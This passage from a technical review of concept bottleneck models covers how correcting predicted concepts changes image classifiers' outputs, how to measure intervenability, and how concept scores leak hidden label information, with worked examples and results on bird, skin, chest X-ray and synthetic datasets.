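Here y is the current prediction, y₀ and y₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to 0 or 1, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The rule ranks concepts higher when their true value is likely to change the prediction a lot. For comparison, Shin and colleagues ranked concepts by their actual error, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the true values beforehand.

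On the bird photographs, 20 corrections in random order lowered the species error by less than 4 percentage points, while 20 chosen by uncertainty lowered it by more than 16. Halving the error took 43 random corrections or 12 chosen by uncertainty. When the researchers corrected whole groups of concepts, the difference was smaller, with 11 random groups needed or 7 chosen by uncertainty. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concept labels from medical experts, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random order was smaller than on the birds. Ranking concepts by their actual error did very well on every dataset, so better rules may be possible.

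How well some rules work depends on how the model was trained. Choosing the concept whose correction is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label the most did worse than random order on sequentially and jointly trained models. For most rules, sharing a total number of corrections across photographs, with more for the difficult ones, lowered the error further than making the same number in each photograph.

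Comparing models by the number of corrections assumes that each correction changes only the concept the person corrected. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which some concepts follow from others by logical rules, such as "C₃ holds if C₁ and C₂ hold". Correcting C₁ can change C₃ and whatever depends on C₃. One correction in this model may therefore change as many concepts as several corrections in an ordinary CBM, so the horizontal axes of the two models' intervention curves are not equivalent.

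The order in which concepts are corrected affects the error at intermediate steps, but not the error before any corrections or after all of them. When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the species error on birds fell to 0%, but the error on SkinCon was still around 29%. They used synthetic data to find out why datasets differ so much. When they hid half of the relevant concepts from the model, an error of about 13% remained after all corrections, and when they hid none, the error fell to zero.

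The perfect result on birds is also partly due to the majority vote on the labels, which gives all birds of a species the same values, so entering all 112 true values gives the model a standard description of the species.

On SkinCon, correcting concepts made the sequential and joint models' predictions worse on average, regardless of the rule used to choose which concepts to correct. Shin and colleagues suspect that the cause is the short concept list and possibly leakage, which the next section examines.

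### Intervenability as a number

Intervention curves are awkward to compare, because one may start lower while another falls faster. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduce the effect of corrections to a single number. In the notation used so far, where g produces the concept scores and f is the task head, their definition is

intervenability = E₍ₓ,c,y₎ E_c′∼π [ L(f(g(x)), y) − L(f(c′), y) ].

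L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The first term is the loss before the intervention and the second is the loss after it, so a positive difference means the intervention helped. The edited concept list is c′, and π is the distribution from which the edits come. The edits might set three randomly chosen concepts to their true values, or they might follow one of Shin and colleagues' rules. The two E's take the average over all cases in the data and over all edits.

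Suppose a model has two concepts and computes the probability that the label is 1 as

p = sigmoid(4c₁ + 2c₂ − 3),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The true label is 1 and both concepts are present, but the model has given them scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The sum in the brackets is 0.8 + 1.8 − 3 = −0.4, so p is 0.401. The loss is −ln(p), which comes to 0.913. The table gives the effect of each possible correction.

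| Concepts corrected | p | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 | 0.913 | |
| c₁ only | 0.943 | 0.059 | 0.854 |
| c₂ only | 0.450 | 0.798 | 0.115 |
| Both | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.864 |

If π picks one of the two concepts at random, the intervenability for this case is the average of 0.854 and 0.115, or 0.484. Other choices of π give very different results for the same model. The uncertainty rule picks c₁, because 0.2 is closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is, and the intervenability becomes 0.854. The contribution rule compares 0.2 × 4 with 0.9 × 2 and picks c₂, which gives 0.115. Because this rule multiplies by the predicted score, it tends to skip concepts that the model has wrongly scored near zero, such as c₁, even though correcting c₁ improves the prediction more here.

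A gain in this sense does not always change the model's answer. Correcting c₂ alone raises p from 0.401 to 0.450, but 0 is still the more probable label. The intervention curves for birds plot how many answers are wrong, so they would show no improvement in this case.

The measure also depends on how many mistakes there are to correct. If the model had scored both concepts at 0.9, p would have been 0.917 from the start, and one random correction would have gained only about 0.02, even though the task head reacts to its inputs in the same way. A small gain can therefore mean that the concept scores were already good, so a fair comparison between models needs the loss before intervention as well as the gain. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* mixes 10% random noise into its test inputs to make the conditions more realistic, which presumably also leaves more concept errors to correct.

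### Correcting a network that has no concept layer

Ordinary networks have no list of concepts to edit. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). But Koh and colleagues concluded that probing does not allow interventions, because even a good probe doesn't show how to change the activations so that this one concept changes.

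Laguna and colleagues propose a way to do it. They cut the trained network at a middle layer, so that g now turns the input into activations z and f turns z into the output. They then proceed in three steps:

1. They train a probe q to predict the concepts from z, using a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. For a desired concept list c′, they search for new activations z′ that minimise λ·L_c(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first part is small if the probe reads the desired concepts from z′. The second is the distance from the original activations, which keeps the edit small. The number λ sets the balance between them.
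3. They pass z′ through the rest of the network and obtain a new output, f(z′).

If the probe is linear and reads a single concept, the edit moves the activations along the direction the probe uses. The output changes only if the rest of the network is sensitive to that direction, which it may not be. For example, a probe may detect a fracture from the network's activations even though the later layers don't use that information.

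This suggests training the later layers to respond. The intervenability of such a network is the same average as before, with f(z′) in place of f(c′), and since the measure is differentiable, gradient-based training can increase it. Laguna and colleagues warn that doing so naively may hurt the predictions, which makes sense because the gap between the two losses also widens if the unedited prediction gets worse. They therefore add the ordinary loss to the objective. It cancels the loss before the edit, and what remains is

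minimise E[ L(f(z′), y) ].

The network learns to predict the right label from edited activations. A more general loss, (1 − β)·L(f(z), y) + β·L(f(z′), y), also trains it to predict well from unedited activations. The experiments used β = 1 and trained only f. Because g was fixed, the activations didn't change and the probe remained valid.

### Chest X-rays

The most realistic test used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston. Its 14 yes/no labels come from radiologists' reports. The models had to predict the label that records whether there was any finding at all. The other 13 labels were the concepts.

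Correcting concepts in the untuned network did not improve its predictions. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network did not rely strongly on these concepts. After fine-tuning, corrections helped, and the network outperformed a jointly trained CBM. In post-hoc CBMs, corrections improved predictions slightly, had no effect or made them worse, even with a residual channel. Laguna and colleagues saw the same pattern on synthetic data with an incomplete concept set, and mention leakage as a possible cause. The results come from ten training runs, and those on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, were similar.

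Fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy, measured here by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before any correction, the tuned network scored 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the untuned network, 0.801 for the post-hoc CBM and 0.765 for the ordinary CBM.

Untuned networks sometimes improve when their concepts are corrected. Laguna and colleagues found this on AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 85 attributes, although fine-tuned networks again responded more than the CBM did. That task is much simpler, and all animals of a species have the same attributes. An ordinary network may learn to depend on such attributes without fine-tuning, but the chest X-ray results show that this needs to be tested.

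The fine-tuned chest X-ray network is intervenable, but fine-tuning has hardly made it more transparent. The same deep network still turns the image into activations, and the later layers still receive those activations instead of concepts. The probe is used only when someone makes a correction, so the concept list a doctor reads for an unedited X-ray plays no part in the prediction, which may depend on other information in the activations. The list's accuracy also barely changed, with an average concept AUROC of 0.743 before fine-tuning and 0.744 after.

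A network that responds to corrected concepts is using those concepts once the edit has been made. Fine-tuning teaches the later layers what to do with activations that a search has pushed towards the true concepts. Intervenability does not measure how much the same directions contribute to an ordinary prediction. In a CBM, by contrast, the task head receives only the concept scores, so at least the last step can be inspected.

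### What a good result depends on

Intervenability is an average, so a model can score well even if some corrections make its predictions much worse. A later section covers a stricter definition that rules this out. The average is also only as informative as the edits and labels used to compute it.

True labels may not match the corrections people would make. Koh and colleagues call their own bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species have the same concept values. A person looking at one photograph may be unable to see a wing, or may see something that contradicts the species label. Shin and colleagues investigated both situations.

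Some researchers enter 0 for any concept not visible in the photograph. To test this shortcut, Shin and colleagues selected bird photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have had no effect. With the shortcut, the species error rose with every intervention, to more than seven times its original level. The training labels list a black tern as having black wings even when its wings are out of view. Entering 0 contradicts those labels, because a yes/no concept cannot distinguish "not visible" from "absent".

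The majority vote causes the opposite problem. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, but a few have white ones. If a birdwatcher correctly enters "white" for one of these birds, the correction can lead to the wrong species because the model has learned that black terns are black underneath. The simulated expert instead enters "black", which is false for this bird, and the prediction improves. Shin and colleagues worry about this problem with sensitive concepts such as race. If most physicians in a dataset were white, a model might recognise an Asian physician as a physician only after someone entered the wrong race.

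The chest X-rays have a different weakness. An X-ray that shows a fracture or fluid in the lungs presumably counts as having a finding, so the true concept values nearly determine the answer, and a doctor who could fill in the whole concept list would hardly need a model to predict it. The concepts and the answer also come from the same reports. This overlap makes the untuned network's failure to respond to corrections more significant and the tuned network's response less impressive.

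The knee experiment is perhaps closest to real use, because its concept values describe individual X-rays and mostly come from a single radiologist instead of a panel. Koh and colleagues took the result as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would require careful studies with people. A later section covers studies in which people make the corrections themselves.

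Scores are also harder to interpret when developers train a model to do well on the measure itself. Laguna and colleagues' fine-tuning does this directly, and other researchers build "intervention-aware" models by simulating corrections during training. Such training is reasonable, since a model without it may respond poorly to corrections, as the joint knee model with λ at 0.01 did. But a high score then shows mainly that the model has learned to use the kind of edit it was trained on. Laguna and colleagues kept one fixed intervention strategy throughout fine-tuning. Their test images were new to the network, but a doctor might correct other combinations of concepts, correct only the findings that seem important, or make mistakes. Testing with edits that differ from those in training would show how well the model responds to other kinds of correction.

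### Wrong corrections and shuffled labels

A better prediction after correct edits does not by itself show that the named concepts caused the improvement. Two recent papers add comparisons that help rule out other explanations.

One way to test whether a model's output depends on its concepts is to deliberately set them to wrong values, which should make the output worse if it does. In the example with two concepts, setting c₁ to 0 raises the loss from 0.913 to 1.463, and setting c₂ to 0 raises it to 2.305. The loss would hardly change if the model received its information by another route.

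Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, plotted curves for correct and incorrect interventions on datasets of birds, animals and celebrity faces. They compared an ordinary CBM, a concept embedding model (CEM) and their own CBM variant, which adds a training term that encourages the network's internal filters to form distinct groups. On birds, correct values helped the ordinary CBM most, their variant almost as much, and the CEM least. When they set every concept to a wrong value, their variant lost more accuracy than the CEM. Results on the other two datasets were similar.

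This fits the design of the CEM, whose concept vectors still depend on the photograph after a correction. The variant and the CEM classified 68.7% and 68.8% of the birds correctly before any intervention, so a difference in starting accuracy can't explain the result. Huang and colleagues interpret the stronger reaction as a sign that less information bypasses the concepts, but say it does not measure leakage directly. Each curve comes from a single training run, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

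Sensitivity to wrong corrections is evidence that the concepts control the output, but it isn't always desirable. People make mistakes, and a hospital might prefer a model that remains fairly accurate when a doctor enters a wrong value. Such a model would look worse in this test because it can use other information. A developer still has to decide how much control to give the concepts.

The other comparison shuffles the concept labels. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds a model on CLIP that converts both the image and each class name into concept scores, then picks the class whose scores best match those of the image. The intervention adds a fixed amount to the score of every concept that the labels mark as present, rather than replacing the score. Shuffling keeps the number of marked concepts per image and the overall frequency of each concept,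 but breaks the link between the labels and the scores they belong to. If raising any few scores were enough to improve the prediction, the shuffled labels would work as well as the real ones.

| Test set | No intervention | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general photographs) | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| CUB (birds) | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

The true labels raised accuracy on both datasets and the shuffled labels did not, so the gain depends on which scores the intervention changes. On the bird dataset, the true labels corrected 60.67% of the wrong predictions but made 9.92% of the correct ones wrong. Shi and colleagues found that stronger interventions did considerably more damage.

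However, the way the labels were made leaves another explanation open. An object detector produced them, searching each training image only for concepts on a list written for the correct class. The list for a photograph of a goldfish might include orange fins but not a steering wheel. If the test labels were made the same way, any concept marked as present is a clue to the class, even if the detector was wrong and the concept isn't in the photograph.

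An analysis in the paper's appendix suggests that this hint improves accuracy considerably. Shi and colleagues removed every concept that was not on the correct class's list, without adding any information about what the photograph showed. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, nearly as much as with the intervention. They present this as a diagnostic, not as a way to use the model. Much of the gain from true labels could therefore come from information about the class, and their shuffling removes both that information and the information about the image.

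A stricter control would swap concept labels only between photographs of the same class. The swapped labels would still hint at the class but would no longer describe the individual photograph. If accuracy stayed as high as with the true labels, the corrections would be helping by revealing the class. This control would be useless on the standard bird labels, because the majority vote has already given every photograph of a species the same concept list.

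## Do concept scores carry hidden information?

Leakage, the extra task information in concept scores, may be why corrections made some of the skin-disease models worse. A small example shows how leakage can mislead someone reading the scores and undermine a correction.

Suppose a dataset has two equally common bird species, and every bird in it has a striped chest. A model scores "striped chest" at 0.6 for every photograph of the first species and 0.9 for every photograph of the second. If scores above 0.5 count as "present", all the concept predictions are correct. But the task head can also tell the species apart every time by using 0.75 as a dividing line.

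Information theory puts numbers on this. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, which for two equally common species is 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and some other quantity s is

I(s; y) = H(y) − H(y | s),

the part of that uncertainty that disappears once s is known. Both species have stripes, so the true concept holds 0 bits about the species. The score holds 1 bit, which is everything there is to know. A reader who sees "striped chest: present" next to both predictions will think the stripes had something to do with them, but the stripes can't explain why the two predictions differ.

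Now a birdwatcher confirms the stripes in every photograph by entering 1. Because 1 is above 0.75, the head predicts the second species each time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50% even though every entry is true. Concept accuracy was 100% throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

### The first demonstrations

The cleanest way to demonstrate leakage is to choose concepts that carry no information about the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) did this with synthetic datasets. A standard CBM, whose head receives the scores with their decimals, still predicted the labels with high accuracy. When the head received only yes/no values, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The concepts were uninformative by design, so the difference must come from leakage.

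Two papers had warned of this a year earlier. One of them, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), applied post-hoc interpretability methods to trained CBMs to see which parts of the input the concept predictions depended on. It concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. This casts doubt on the concepts' names, but it does not measure how much information about the label the concept scores carry, and post-hoc methods can be unfaithful to the model. The next section covers more direct tests, including some that probe bird models for information that doesn't come from the named body part.

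*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) traced the problem to the flexibility of "soft" scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Switching to "hard" yes/no scores may not solve it, because the paper found that these can leak too. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts captured more information about the images than one might expect.

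Ten equally common digits have an entropy of about 3.3 bits, so four yes/no answers, which allow 16 combinations, are enough in principle to tell them apart. Random questions won't divide the digits neatly, but a few more of them may be enough to distinguish most digits. Hard scores therefore remove any information hidden in the decimals, but combinations of scores can still carry information about the label. A model that learns its concepts together with the task can still learn combinations that help predict the label.

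The paper also examined concept whitening, a method that encourages the scores to be uncorrelated. A single score could still encode several concepts, and the scores could still depend on each other in ways that correlation doesn't measure. The paper recommended training models to minimise the mutual information between scores directly, but warned that even this would not guarantee one concept per score.

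### A separate place for missing information

Hard scores lower accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, because they can't carry the information the list leaves out. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* summarises two remedies that Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2022. One is a hard side channel, which learns the additional information explicitly instead of leaving it hidden in the concept scores. Like other residuals, the channel can't be interpreted, but the developer knows where the extra information is and can switch the channel off to see how much accuracy depends on it.

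The other remedy is to predict the yes/no concepts one after another, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. This lets the model represent correlations between concepts. For example, birds with black wings often have black backs. When a person corrects one concept, the model uses weighted random sampling to update the others.

These models control what reaches the head but don't change the underlying scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the scores still contain the extra information before rounding. In the striped-chest example, rounding 0.6 and 0.9 to 1 would stop the head from using the difference between them, but a person who inspects the decimals would still see that difference, which has nothing to do with stripes.

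### Impurity between concepts

Leakage can be harder to prove in real datasets than with uninformative concepts, because real concepts predict the label and each other. A measure of leakage therefore has to separate the information that belongs in a concept's score from the information that doesn't.

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduced two scores for this. The first, the oracle impurity score (OIS), asks whether the model's score for one concept predicts other concepts better than it should. The researcher trains a small network for every ordered pair of concepts, to predict the true value of concept j from the model's score for concept i. The AUROCs of these networks form a matrix π(ĉ, c), where ĉ stands for the predicted scores and c for the true values. A second matrix, π(c, c), contains the AUROCs when the true concept i is used instead. The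 score is

OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where k is the number of concepts and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose there are two concepts, and each one's true value predicts the other with an AUROC of 0.6, but the model's scores do so with 0.9. If nothing else differs, the OIS is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42.

The second score, the niche impurity score (NIS), measures information spread over several concepts. For each true concept, it excludes the most closely related learned concepts, called the niche, and measures how well all the others predict the true concept. The result is averaged over all concepts and over niches of different sizes. A value of about 0.5 means that the remaining concepts predict no better than chance.

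Both impurity scores can be computed without task labels, but neither measures how much a concept score reveals about the label. In the striped-chest example, there is no other concept to predict, so both would show no impurity even though the concept score reveals the species. The OIS also takes a lot of computation for long concept lists because it needs a separate network for each ordered pair of concepts. The 112 concepts in the bird data form 12,432 such pairs.

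### Leakage about the label

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines two scores in terms of mutual information. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

This is the information that the model's score holds about the label, minus what the true concept holds, as a share of the total uncertainty. For "striped chest" it is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. A negative difference means that the model has learned the concept poorly, and the formula turns it into zero. The interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts:

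ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

A model's overall CTL is the average over all concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over all pairs of concepts. Calculating either score requires true concept labels, and calculating the CTL also requires task labels.

The paper validated these scores in three ways. It first applied them to independently trained models with hard concepts, which it treats as free of leakage by construction. CTL and ICL were not significantly different from zero, but the OIS was clearly above zero on every dataset and about as high as for models that leaked considerably. The OIS formula may contribute to this because it squares the differences, so a concept score that predicts too little counts the same as one that predicts too much.

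The second test used pairs of models that ordinary metrics could not distinguish. On 3dshapes, a set of images of simple coloured objects, two jointly trained models both had 100% concept and task accuracy. They differed only in λ, the weight on the concepts in training, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. The researchers gave each model's head the true values of all concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a head trained separately on true values. The model with λ = 0.1 matched the separate head, but the model with λ = 0.01 fell short by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL detected this difference, but the OIS varied too much between runs to do so.

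Finally, the researchers trained a range of models in eight settings and correlated each leakage score with this shortfall. The CTL did best overall, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84, all statistically significant. On the bird photographs, the correlations were 0.72 for CTL, 0.67 for ICL and 0.44 for OIS. On HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images, they were 0.49, 0.41 and −0.06. The researchers say that both of their scores systematically outperform the OIS, but their results support this only for the CTL, since the OIS was slightly ahead of the ICL in three of the eight settings.

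The shortfall is an imperfect standard for validating leakage scores, as the paper acknowledges. A large shortfall shows that leakage has occurred, but leakage can also occur when the shortfall is small. Concept embedding models with more leakage may even respond better to corrections. These models are given corrected concepts during training, which the paper identifies as the source of a further kind of leakage it calls alignment leakage. A leakage score that perfectly predicted the effect of corrections would therefore be measuring something other than leakage.

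The same scores suggest that training with a higher λ can reduce leakage. As λ rose, leakage fell and then levelled off above zero, at a value that depended on the type of model. With λ above about 10, training began to give the task too little weight.

### Scores that leak only in combination

The CTL measures one score at a time, so it can miss information that several scores carry jointly. Suppose two concepts are present in every photograph and the model scores each of them either 0.6 or 0.9. It gives both concepts the same score for the first species and different scores for the second. Within each species, the two possible pairs of scores are equally common. Neither score alone helps identify the species, so the CTL is zero. The two scores are independent, so the ICL is also zero. But together they identify the species with certainty.

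The measure proposed by *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* would detect this, because it considers all the scores at once. It is the conditional mutual information

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | c, ĉ),

or how much the predicted scores add about the label for someone who already knows every true concept. In the example it is 1 bit. It also avoids a weakness of averaging, since one completely leaky concept among 112 harmless ones would raise the average CTL by less than 0.01. The price is that the researcher must estimate information in a space with as many dimensions as there are concepts, which takes far more data than looking at one score.

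### Why a narrow layer is not a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues called their models bottlenecks because the input affects the prediction only through the concept scores. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this limits the number of scores but not the information in each. The usual training objective rewards a score for predicting its concept and does not penalise it for carrying other information. In the extreme case, a single score could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the objective, provided the concept could be read from it.

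Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty for exactly this. Let zⱼ be the raw score for concept j, before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. Each concept value has a fixed target t, which is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". Training then minimises

task loss + β · Σ concept loss + γ · Σ (zⱼ − t(cⱼ))².

The last term is new, and γ sets its strength. It is intended to minimise I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information about the photograph that remains in the score once the concept is known. Almudévar and colleagues also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores during training, so score differences that are small compared with the noise are of little use to the head.

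In the striped-chest example, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to raw scores of about 0.4 and 2.2. The penalties are about 6.7 and 0.6, so training pulls both scores towards 3, and the closer they get to 3, the less the head can use them to tell the species apart. The targets also give a person the values to enter when correcting a concept, 3 or −3, whereas Koh and colleagues had to use percentiles of the scores seen in training.

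Almudévar and colleagues tested for leakage by leaving some attributes out of the concept list and checking whether the scores still carried information about them. On the bird data, for example, the models learned the attributes in 12 of 27 groups, and the other 15 stayed hidden. The researchers trained one classifier to predict a hidden attribute from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. The difference between the two gives the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that the scores remove. The table shows the results as percentages, with the minimal CBM at the highest of three values of γ.

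| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary CBM | Hidden information, CEM | Hidden information, minimal CBM | Task accuracy, ordinary CBM | Task accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5 | 27.2 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
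| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On MPI3D, a dataset of simple objects, the ordinary CBM recognised almost every shape, while a variant with hard concepts reached 24.2% accuracy and the minimal CBM 24.9%. The latter two could use only the concepts, so most of the ordinary CBM's accuracy must have come from leakage. The ordinary CBM's concept scores also contained information about the object's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. The minimal CBM removed this information completely at every value of γ.

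The improvement on photographs is much smaller. On CIFAR-10 the penalty hardly changed the hidden information, and on the birds the difference between 3.8 ± 0.8 and 2.4 ± 1.0 could be due to chance. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the hidden information remains difficult for such varied images, and suspect that success depends on the capacity of the underlying network. Concept accuracy on the birds fell slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

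On Shapes3D, a low measurement of hidden information can be misleading. With the weakest penalty, the scores removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the hidden attributes, yet task accuracy was still 100%, so the model evidently still had all the information it needed to name the shape. With the medium penalty, the hidden information fell to 0.2% and accuracy fell to 32.2%. One possible reason is that the measure tracks information about the hidden attributes, while the scores only have to carry enough information to identify the answer.

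Almudévar and colleagues also plotted intervention curves for the three sets of photographs. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the ordinary CBM's error, as one would expect if the head relied on leaked information that the corrections overwrote. Hard-concept variants mostly avoided this. The minimal CBM with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, especially while some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, where all models leaked little, the methods' curves were nearly identical.

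On MPI3D and Shapes3D, corrections hardly changed any model's accuracy. A leak-free model can use only the information in its concepts, and here the concepts contain little information about the shape. Removing leakage ensures that concept scores carry only information about their concepts, but it doesn't make corrections more useful unless those concepts are informative. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy should not count against their method, because it comes from relying less on hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga, who thinks some leakage is harmless, would disagree, and a later section discusses his argument.

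### Random concepts in post-hoc models

The named concepts in post-hoc CBMs may add little or nothing to accuracy. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained a new head on the resulting scores. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of the original network without a bottleneck. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones. This held for birds, general photographs and synthetic images.

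The head succeeds because it can undo the mixing. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the random scores are a₁ + 2a₂ and 3a₁ − a₂. With two equations and two unknowns, the head can recover both activations and classify the image as the original network did. Real networks have many more activations, but these tend to vary together, so there are far fewer independent unknowns. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, if the activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions and the original classifier is linear, m random scores are enough to reproduce its predictions exactly.

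High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a score measures the concept it is named after. Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness for the part of the model that computes the scores. This part is faithful if its expected error against the true concepts, on the task's own images, is as low as possible. Their definition differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's because it doesn't cover how the head uses the scores.

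They tested it on Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, giving 36 classes. They judged each set of scores with both the head the model had learned and an "oracle" head that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. The oracle head works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept training | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy with the model's own head | Accuracy with the oracle head |
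|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visually different images, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned heads' results were almost perfect throughout, which hid every failure. In the last row, even the concept accuracy looks respectable, although the oracle head barely beat chance (0.028). The detector, Grounding DINO, recognised the concepts in these images poorly. A model that learns from it to mark most concepts absent can still get most entries right, as on the bird data.

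The third row shows that a model can learn the right concept from labels with errors if the errors are unrelated to the network's activations, because they cancel out in training. Consistent errors don't cancel out, so if a labeller reports "boat" whenever it sees water, the model learns to find water and call it a boat. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both the size of the labelling errors and their correlation with the activations. The correlation alone would have been misleading, because it was slightly lower for the object detector's labels than for CLIP's (0.142 against 0.152), even though the detector did far worse with the oracle head.

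For concepts learned from other images, as in the second row, they train a classifier to distinguish those images from the task's images by their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On Elements, this distance correlated at more than 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. Developers could use it widely, because it doesn't require concept labels for the task. However, Elements consists of geometric shapes on white backgrounds, unlike the natural images that CLIP and Grounding DINO learned from, so these labellers may fail less severely on ordinary photographs.

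### Where the measures disagree

Schmalwasser and colleagues also applied two leakage measures to their models, with puzzling results. NICC, which Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin published in 2025, was highest (0.556) for the model whose concept predictions were perfect and lowest (0.411) for the one trained on visually different images. The other measure, conditional mutual information, stayed between 0.0040 and 0.0048 for all models.

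The conditional information values are low because the true concepts determine the class on Elements, so H(y | c) is zero and no score can add anything about the label. The true value must be exactly zero for every model, and the reported values are presumably estimation error. NICC also takes into account how the head uses the scores, and is zero by definition for the oracle head. Schmalwasser and colleagues interpret the NICC of 0.556 as a sign that the learned head exploits extra information even though the concept predictions are perfect. A developer who used only one of the two measures could conclude that this model leaks more than the others or that it does not leak at all, depending on the measure.

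The evidence on the OIS also conflicts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found that it was too noisy to compare models and failed to identify leak-free ones. Almudévar and colleagues found that it tracked the hidden information well, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90 across the five datasets. The results may differ because the two studies compared different models. Almudévar and colleagues included both ordinary networks with no concept training and minimal CBMs with almost no leakage, and an imprecise measure can rank such different models correctly while failing to separate similar ones.

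*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports another problem that the OIS and NIS miss. Both indicated no impurity in a series of models of different depths, but a test that altered the images found that some of the models relied much more than others on irrelevant regions. The OIS and NIS are computed by comparing the model's concept scores with concept labels, so they don't measure which part of the image a concept score came from.

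### Errors in estimating information

Mutual information has an exact definition, but researchers can only estimate it from a limited number of images. The simplest method sorts the scores into bins and counts how often each class falls into each bin. Even when the score and the label are unrelated, chance makes the counts uneven, and the estimate comes out positive. With a bins, b classes and N images, the average error is roughly

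(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

For ten bins, 200 species and all 11,788 bird photographs, this is about 0.11 bits. For the true concept, which has only two values, it is about 0.01 bits. The CTL subtracts one estimate from the other, so a score with no leakage would still appear to have about 0.1 bits of it.

That is a small share of the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species, but differences between models can be small too. The CTL uses a better method, based on distances between neighbouring data points, which doesn't need bins but still relies on a finite sample. The max(0, …) in the formula adds another upward bias, because it keeps errors above zero and discards those below, so they can't cancel when averaged over many concepts.

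Leakage estimates that use trained classifiers can be too low or too high. A classifier that fits poorly makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, which leads to an underestimate of leakage if that classifier uses the scores and an overestimate if it uses only the true concepts. In the example where two scores leak only in combination, a linear classifier would detect no leakage, because no weighted sum of the scores separates "equal" from "different".

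Even a perfect estimate of mutual information would not show how much of that information the head uses. Scores of 0.60001 and 0.60002 for the two species carry the same 1 bit as scores of 0.6 and 0.9, but an ordinary head could hardly learn to use so small a difference. Exact mutual information includes everything that could in principle be decoded, while an estimate includes what its method can detect, which may be more or less than the head uses.

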